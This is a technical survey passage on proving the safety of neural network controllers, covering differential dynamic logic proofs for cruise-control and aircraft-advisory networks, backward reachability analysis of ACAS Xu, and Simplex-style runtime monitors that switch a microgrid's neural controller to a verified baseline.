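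Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE:

1. Prove in dL that a control envelope is safe, using a loop invariant.
2. Derive a formula that states which outputs the envelope permits in each state. An existing technique, ModelPlex, does this automatically.
3. Search for a state in the invariant where the network's output violates the formula.

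If a sound verifier shows that no such state exists, the system with the network stays safe indefinitely. To prove this, Teuber and colleagues write the network as a dL program that chooses any output and discards the run unless that output matches the network's. From any state in the invariant, this program takes only actions that the envelope allows. The resulting motion therefore keeps the state in the invariant, and the same argument applies to the next action.

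The method also lets users add a test after each period of motion to restrict the states to the range on which they trained the network. A failed test discards the run, so the proof doesn't cover what happens once the system leaves that range. Users have to show separately that the system stays within the range.

### Cruise control with a network

In the cruise-control example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them and v the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative when the car is closing in. The network chooses a, the rate at which v changes, between −100 and 100. A positive a means braking. The network acts at least every 0.1 seconds. (In metres and seconds, full braking would be about ten times gravity, so these numbers do not describe a real car.)

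The invariant is p > 0 and p ≥ v²/200. For a car that is closing in, this means that full braking can still prevent a collision. The network's choice must preserve this until the next decision, so the main part of the condition is

p + 0.1v + 0.005a > (v + 0.1a)²/200.

Another part covers the case where the car stops closing in before the 0.1 seconds are over. The gap is then smallest partway through, so checking only at the end would miss it.

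Suppose the gap is 5 and the car is closing in at 25. The state is in the invariant because the car needs a gap of only 25²/200 = 3.125 to stop closing in. If the network chooses a = 0, the gap falls to 2.5 but the car still needs 3.125, so that choice is forbidden and the network must brake with a above 21.6. Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 units that makes a wrong decision near this state, and a simulated run through that decision ends in a crash.

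### Handling the polynomial conditions

The condition contains squared terms, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed logical form. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which works in three stages.

Mosaic first encloses each polynomial condition between linear ones. For example, with the invariant p ≥ v²/200 and closing speeds v up to 100, any gap p of at least 50 is enough, while a gap below 12.5 is too small at speeds above 50. These crude bounds leave the states in between undecided, so Mosaic uses finer ones and keeps the original polynomial for later.

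Mosaic then divides the network's inputs into non-overlapping regions and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region, so the verifier has to compute the network's outputs only once per region. For one of the aircraft networks, expanding the conditions directly could produce 39 trillion combinations, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

The last stage removes false alarms caused by the linear bounds. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active, as the racket's network was on either side of 5 m/s. When the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic takes the surrounding linear region and uses an SMT solver to check the original polynomial conditions there. The solver then handles only the network's few inputs rather than its hundreds of units. In theory, the method finds a violation exactly when one exists, but its worst-case running time doubles with each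 additional ReLU unit.

Analysing the cruise-control networks took between 47 and 300 seconds. The four-layer network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, violations remained only at gaps below 0.08 and low speeds. With an emergency brake for those states, the proof covers a trip of any length within the modelled range.

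They also tried four tools that follow reachable states forwards, on 0.009% of the states. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. Mosaic took 124 seconds to check the retrained network over the whole range. Mosaic could build on a safety proof for an envelope, which the forward tools didn't have. The comparison therefore shows how much that proof reduced the remaining work, but it is little evidence of how well the forward tools do their usual job.

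In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in random wind. It flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Testing had missed them because they lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the simulated wind.

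### Vertical advisories: two networks pass and six fail

The main test was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, similar to the VerticalCAS benchmark in the verification competition. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units, and the previous advisory again determines which network is used. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

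Jeannin and colleagues had already proved a control envelope for this problem in dL, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse its invariant. They considered intruders in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible collision and up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship.

| Advisory in force | Result | Run time (hours) | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – |
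| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

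Most of the run time went into listing every violation. The first one appeared after 2 to 83 minutes, depending on the network. For "do not climb", the linear bounds produced false alarms, and only the exact check could complete the proof.

In one violation, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min when the network reverses the advisory to a descent at the same rate, and a near collision follows six seconds later. Suppose, for example, that the ownship is climbing at 25 feet per second (1,500 ft/min) and is level with an intruder six seconds away. If it keeps climbing, it will be 150 feet above the intruder when they meet. If it reverses at a third of gravity, the rate in the model, it needs 4.7 seconds to reach the new descent rate and ends up only 33 feet below the intruder. The state before the decision was safe, and the jump to the new advisory made the collision unavoidable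 or nearly so.

The two successful proofs do not show that the whole system is safe, because the induction works only if every network that can come into use passes. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min, the network for that advisory, which failed the check, makes the next decision. The study also ignored "clear of conflict" advisories, and the table has no row for the network used at the start of an encounter, when no advisory is in force. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found violations for both of the networks that had passed.

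A violation in the table, like a violated jump condition, does not prove that the aircraft can reach that situation. Proving that requires tracing the collision back to the start of an encounter.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analyze the 45 ACAS Xu networks by starting from all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation, then working backwards one second at a time. An encounter is unsafe if it leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active.

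The difficulty is finding which earlier states would have made a network issue the right advisory. Bak and Tran simplify this by rounding the state before the network reads it, which they call quantisation. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so one can run it on each of them without analysing its layers. The first search used a grid spacing of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. This divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces, counting the possible previous advisories.

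For each piece, the search repeats these steps:

1. Compute where the aircraft were one second earlier if the ownship was following the given advisory. The equations of motion are linear for a fixed turn rate, so this step is exact.
2. For each of the five advisories that could have been in force before that, select the corresponding network.
3. Run it on every rounded state in the earlier set, and keep those for which it outputs the given advisory.
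4. Continue backwards from the states that remain.

If every branch ends before reaching 10 nautical miles, the system with rounding is safe. If a branch reaches that distance, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they halve the grid spacing and search again.

The first search found real failures in less than a minute. They report four encounters in detail:

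| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but too slowly to escape |
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The ownship turns back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 498 | The ownship keeps turning right in the last seconds |
| 111 | 390 | Under 500 | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

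The second encounter is the most worrying, because the advisories cause the collision. The intruder approaches from behind. Based on the starting positions and speeds, it would have passed about 4,300 feet away if both aircraft had flown straight. Instead, the system commands a right turn after seven seconds and keeps the ownship turning for most of a minute, until the two aircraft collide.

Switches between networks may contribute to the third encounter, in which the aircraft start at different altitudes with τ at 75 seconds. The system advises no turn until τ falls to 70 seconds. At that point, the network for 60 seconds takes over from the one for 80 seconds, and the system advises the first turn.

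In the fourth encounter, the last change of advisory coincides with a jump in the network's input, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but very different input values. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause of the change. Jirwankar and colleagues avoid this problem by treating angles as points on a circle.

### What the assumptions do to each result

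Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, a pilot or autopilot that follows each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The network failures they found are more serious because they occur even under these ideal conditions. TCAS, by contrast, allows for a five-second delay before the pilot responds.

The same assumptions are a weakness in a proof of safety. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the system was unsafe again. The proof covers the original networks only if engineers also install the rounding step in the aircraft.

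The analysis also checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close 2,400 feet between checks, while the forbidden zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it without the analysis detecting the violation. Bak and Tran note that one could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets. The loop in dL avoids the problem because the motion can stop at any moment, so safety must be proved for every moment.

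Random testing also found failures, but not the same ones as the backward search. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million simulations contained about 17 near collisions on average. In 150 million such simulations, the fastest ownship in a near collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882. With changing vertical separation, only about one in 14 batches of 1.5 million simulations contained a near collision.

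Engineers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce the overall risk of collision in simulations. By this measure, TCAS lowers the risk by a factor of about eight when one of the aircraft has it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause a collision in some encounters, as the ACAS Xu networks do in the tail chase. Teuber and colleagues report that Jeannin and colleagues found unsafe advice in the original ACAS X proposal, so replacing the table with networks is not the only source of such errors.

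### Later proofs and run-time use

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt et al., 2026) divides the proof in a similar way for a car that a network steers in a crosswind using a noisy position sensor. An inductive proof in the theorem prover Agda reduces safety over unlimited time to a property of the network alone. The example models the car's motion in discrete steps for simplicity, so the proof does not cover what happens between steps.

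The highway model of Prebet and colleagues keeps the continuous motion and includes a jump in acceleration that no controller commands. When a car stops or reaches the speed limit, its acceleration immediately drops to zero. The learned controller does not respond until its next decision, so the safety proof has to cover this jump as part of the car's motion.

If a network fails the check, the formula for permitted actions can serve as a safety filter, with a fallback controller replacing forbidden outputs. When the network assigns a probability to each action, the filter can instead choose the most probable permitted action.

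## A microgrid: switching from a neural controller to a verified one

A network that fails its safety check can still be useful if something else takes over before it does harm. The Simplex architecture arranges this with three components:

- an advanced controller, often a neural network, that performs well but has no safety proof;
- a baseline controller that performs less well but has a proof;
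- a decision module, or monitor, that chooses which of the two controls the plant.

The neural network normally controls the plant. If its next command could take the plant to a state from which the baseline can't keep it safe, the monitor switches to the baseline. Unlike a safety filter built on a value function, the baseline then stays in control until the danger has passed.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the monitor's test from a barrier certificate. It applies the method, now called Bb-Simplex, to a microgrid, a small power network that has its own sources and can run with or without the main grid.

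### The hand-over as a jump

The system has two modes, neural and baseline, and the jump between them leaves every voltage and current unchanged. The baseline is a droop controller, a traditional proportional controller for power systems. A purely proportional controller has no memory, whereas one with an integral term would need a starting value when it takes over, and the jump would then have a reset map to check.

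B is the baseline's barrier, and under the baseline's commands it satisfies the same kind of flow condition as the walker's barrier. Nobody has proved such a condition for neural mode, so B may rise as fast as the network's commands can drive it. The monitor must ensure that B is still at most 0 when the baseline takes over. It acts only once per control period, so it can't wait until B reaches 0 and must predict B one period ahead.

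### The switching test

Let η be the length of the control period and u the command that the network proposes. The monitor predicts B at the end of the period with a Taylor expansion of degree n:

B̂ = B + η·B′ + η²·B″/2 + … + ηⁿ·B⁽ⁿ⁾/n!

The derivatives are rates of change over time while the plant follows u. Taylor's theorem limits the error of this prediction to

E = max |B⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| · ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

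where the maximum covers all states within the plant's operating range. The monitor switches to the baseline if either of these conditions holds:

- B̂ + E ≥ 0;
- the state is so close to the edge of the operating range that it might leave within one period.

The range condition is needed because E is valid only inside the range. To check this condition, the monitor shrinks the range by the most that each variable could change in one period under u.

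For a one-variable example, let x be the deviation of a voltage from its reference value, in percent. Values from −3 to 3 are safe. The deviation follows dx/dt = u − x, with time in seconds. The baseline always outputs u = 0, which brings x back towards zero, and its barrier is B = x² − 9. The network chooses u between −10 and 10 every 0.1 seconds, and the operating range for x is −4 to 4. Suppose the network is faulty and always outputs 10.

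| x now | B now | B̂ + E, degree 1 | B̂ + E, degree 2 | True B after 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −8.0 | −3.7 | −5.3 | −5.6 |
| 2.00 | −5.0 | +0.7 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| 2.76 | −1.4 | +5.1 | +3.2 | +2.9 |

With degree 1, E is 2.52, so the monitor switches at x = 2 although the network could safely act for another period. With degree 2, E is 0.21, so the network keeps control at x = 2. The voltage then rises to 2.76, and the monitor switches there, while the state is still certified. The range condition also requires a switch at 2.76, because it allows for a rise of up to 1.4 in one period and so holds only when x is below 2.6.

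### Between readings and after a return

B̂ predicts the value of B at the end of the period, but B can rise above zero and come back before then. Suppose a cart is at 0.9 m and moving at 1 m/s towards a line at 1 m that it must not cross. The baseline accelerates it at −10 m/s², and the barrier is B = p + v²/20 − 1, where p is the position and v the velocity. If the network chooses −4 m/s² for a period of 0.5 seconds, the cart ends where it began, moving away from the line, with B = −0.05. The degree-2 prediction is exact and the test on B̂ passes, even though the cart was past the line, at 1.025 m, halfway through the period.

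The proof by Damare and colleagues assumes that the value at the end of the period bounds the value throughout it, which this example contradicts. There are two easy repairs. The monitor can check the highest value of the Taylor polynomial over the period, or the designer can choose an operating range that contains no unsafe states. With the second repair, the range condition keeps the plant safe between readings, and B̂ is only needed to show that the baseline can take over at the end of the period.

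To return control to the network, the monitor requires −B ≥ mη·|dB/dt|, where m is greater than 1. At its current rate of change, B would then take at least m periods to reach zero. The state must also be far enough inside the operating range to stay there for m periods under any command. With m = 2, x must be below 1.2 in the example, which the baseline reaches nine periods after taking over at 2.76. This delay prevents rapid switching back and forth.

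Damare and colleagues call the return rule a heuristic that doesn't affect safety, but their decision logic, as printed, applies the switching test only when the network is already in control. The first command after control returns to the network therefore goes unchecked. Testing that command too would fix this.

### When the plant changes mode

The 2022 microgrid includes a battery whose dynamics differ between charging and discharging. Damare and colleagues considered only runs in which the battery stayed in one mode. Their 2024 revision, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to plants with several modes.

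The baseline now needs a barrier function for each plant mode and has to satisfy the jump condition between them. The monitor's test also has to cover a mode change in the middle of a control period, because a Taylor expansion based on the old mode's equations and its error bound are both invalid after the jump.

In the voltage example, suppose the battery can change mode at any time, and the change adds 5 to dx/dt. At x = 2, the degree-2 test for the old mode allows a network output of 10. If the battery changes mode immediately after the reading, the voltage deviation reaches 3.24 by the end of the period. Even a change halfway through the period takes it slightly above 3. The monitor must therefore run the test for every mode the plant can reach within the period, as the extended method does. The bounds must hold no matter when the change occurs and must allow for any reset.

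The baseline can have the same problem. Suppose it outputs −5 in the new mode to cancel the battery's effect but reads the mode only once per period. At x = 2.95 in the old mode, it outputs 0. If the mode changes just afterwards, the deviation reaches 3.15. To prevent this, the old mode's certified set has to end at about 2.79 instead of 3.

### When the model is only approximate

The 2024 extension also covers plants whose equations are known only approximately, provided that the error has a known bound, which limits how far the plant's trajectories can stray from the model's. Stony Brook University's *Ph.D. Proposal Defense* (2023), which announces Damare's thesis proposal, describes this part of the work. The definition of the barrier, the method for computing it and the switching test must all include the error bound.

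For the voltage, suppose the model's prediction of x can be wrong by up to 0.05 after one period. Within the operating range, B changes by at most 8 for each unit of x, so the test needs an extra margin of 0.4. At x = 2, this raises the degree-2 result from −1.1 to −0.7, and the network keeps control. If the error could be 0.15, the extra margin would be 1.2, the result would rise to 0.1, and the monitor would have to switch to the verified controller.

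Damare and colleagues compared their analytical model of the microgrid with a more detailed one in RTDS, a real-time simulator that the power industry uses. Across 100 runs in each of three configurations, the largest difference in voltage was 0.21%. This suggests how large the error bound might be but doesn't prove a bound.

### The microgrid experiments

The 2022 experiments control the inverter that connects solar panels to the microgrid. Its main voltage component must stay within 3% of 480 volts. In configuration 1, the solar panels are connected to the main grid. In configuration 2, they are disconnected from it and run with a diesel generator. Configuration 3 adds a discharging battery to configuration 2.

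To certify the baseline, Damare and colleagues rewrote its equations exactly as polynomials and computed the barrier with sums of squares, as they did for the two-mode systems. The resulting polynomials have 41, 67 and 92 terms. The neural controller has four hidden layers of 128 units and was trained on a million simulated steps, with a penalty of 1,000 for any command that would trigger the switching test.

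In 100 runs per configuration, the network settled to within 1 volt of the reference faster than the baseline and then stayed closer to it:

| Configuration | Settling time, network (ms) | Settling time, baseline (ms) | Mean deviation, network (V) | Mean deviation, baseline (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 102.3 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 76.8 | 108.8 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 81.1 | 115.7 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

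The monitor never switched to the baseline in these runs, so they show what the network adds to performance but don't test the hand-over.

To see how early the monitor switches, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that keeps raising the voltage. They used configuration 1 and a Taylor expansion of degree 4. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 control periods on average, at 492.1 volts. Without the monitor, the voltage would have passed the limit of 494.4 volts after 130.2 periods on average, which is 2.8 periods, or about 9 milliseconds, later. The peer-reviewed version of the extended paper (2025) also reports that switches came only a few periods before a violation on average.

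The researchers also attacked the network by slightly changing its input to provoke a command that would trigger a switch. At most 0.008% of attempts succeeded, and the monitor switched in time to keep the plant safe. The attack changed only the network's input. If an attacker could also change the monitor's readings, the proof would no longer apply.

In another test, the diesel generator was disconnected during a run. The voltage fell by 0.114% on average, or by 0.132% when the battery was also disconnected, and the network kept it within the 1-volt tolerance. Because a disconnection changes the plant mode and each of the 2022 certificates covers a fixed configuration, this result is evidence about the network but not about the proof.

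The switching test takes little computation because the monitor only evaluates formulas prepared in advance. The test runs inside the simulator, where the control period is 3.2 milliseconds. The network ran on a remote computer, and sending it the state and receiving a command took 4.34 milliseconds, mostly because of the connection. Each command therefore arrived one period late. The delay affects performance but not safety, as long as the monitor tests the late command against the current state.

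### Backup controllers with different sampling periods

A controller that acts more often uses more processor time, which other control tasks may need. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design several backup controllers with different sampling periods and switch between them. They also require the backup to bring the plant back to normal operation by a deadline, which an ordinary barrier doesn't guarantee.

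They first approximate the plant by linear equations near an operating point. For a given sampling period and backup controller, a matrix M takes the state x from one reading to the next. The method looks for a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx that falls by at least a fraction α each time:

MᵀPM < (1 − α)P,

meaning that the right-hand side minus the left is positive definite. The deadline determines α. If the deviation, measured by √V, has to shrink to 2% of its initial size within 50 readings, V has to shrink to 0.04%, which requires α = 0.145. A backup that acts half as often has only 25 readings and needs α = 0.269.

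The method also uses a barrier to find the backup's certified set, which is the largest region within the safe limits where the backup can keep the state.

Switching between two backups can be unsafe even if each is safe alone. Suppose two backups have

V₁ = x₁² + 4x₂² and V₂ = 4x₁² + x₂²,

and each certifies the states where its own function is at most 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, V₁ is 1 but V₂ is 4, so only the first backup's proof covers this state. Since V₂ is never more than 4V₁, a switch is safe once V₁ has fallen to 0.25. With α = 0.145, this takes at most nine readings. Switching back and forth sooner could even make the system unstable, because each switch can undo the progress made since the last one.

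Adhikary and Dey analyse the Lyapunov functions together and allow a switch between sampling periods only if the functions still decrease at the required overall rate. During operation, an activation policy selects a controller that fits the processor budget, based on the current state and the backups' certified sets. They evaluate safety and recovery time on several benchmarks with limited processing capacity.

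The guarantee depends on the linear model. For the original nonlinear plant, one would also have to bound the error of the linear approximation. The model includes unbounded random noise, but the inequality for V leaves this noise out, so a large enough disturbance could push the state out of a region that the inequality shows to be invariant.

### Has the burden only moved?

Simplex avoids having to verify the network, but the model, the monitor and the baseline still have to be correct. For the microgrid, checking these is easier than verifying the network, because the baseline is a standard controller with known equations, while the neural controller has about 200,000 parameters. The proof for the baseline also remains valid when the network changes, which allows Bb-Simplex to retrain the network while the baseline is in control.

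This approach is less attractive when no good baseline exists. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that there is no direct way to create a trusted baseline and monitor for nonlinear systems, which limits the use of Simplex. Even a verifiable baseline may have a small certified set, in which case the monitor switches often and the plant loses much of the benefit of the network.

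Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the baseline in advance. The monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked, as a fallback. Before it accepts a new command from the advanced controller, it simulates that command followed by a new sequence from the baseline. It accepts the command only if the whole run is safe, and otherwise uses the stored sequence. Both controllers can then be neural networks. In one case study, networks prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, although they sometimes output unsafe commands.

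This moves work from the design stage to the monitor, which has to finish its checks before the next command is due. If the plant's behaviour is uncertain, the monitor has to compute reachable sets while the plant operates, instead of running a single simulation. The stored sequence must also end somewhere the plant can remain safe. A ground robot can end by stopping, but an aircraft needs another safe state because it can't stop in flight.

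Both versions still depend on the model. If the real battery changes mode in a way the model doesn't include, the monitor can approve a command that takes the voltage past its limit.
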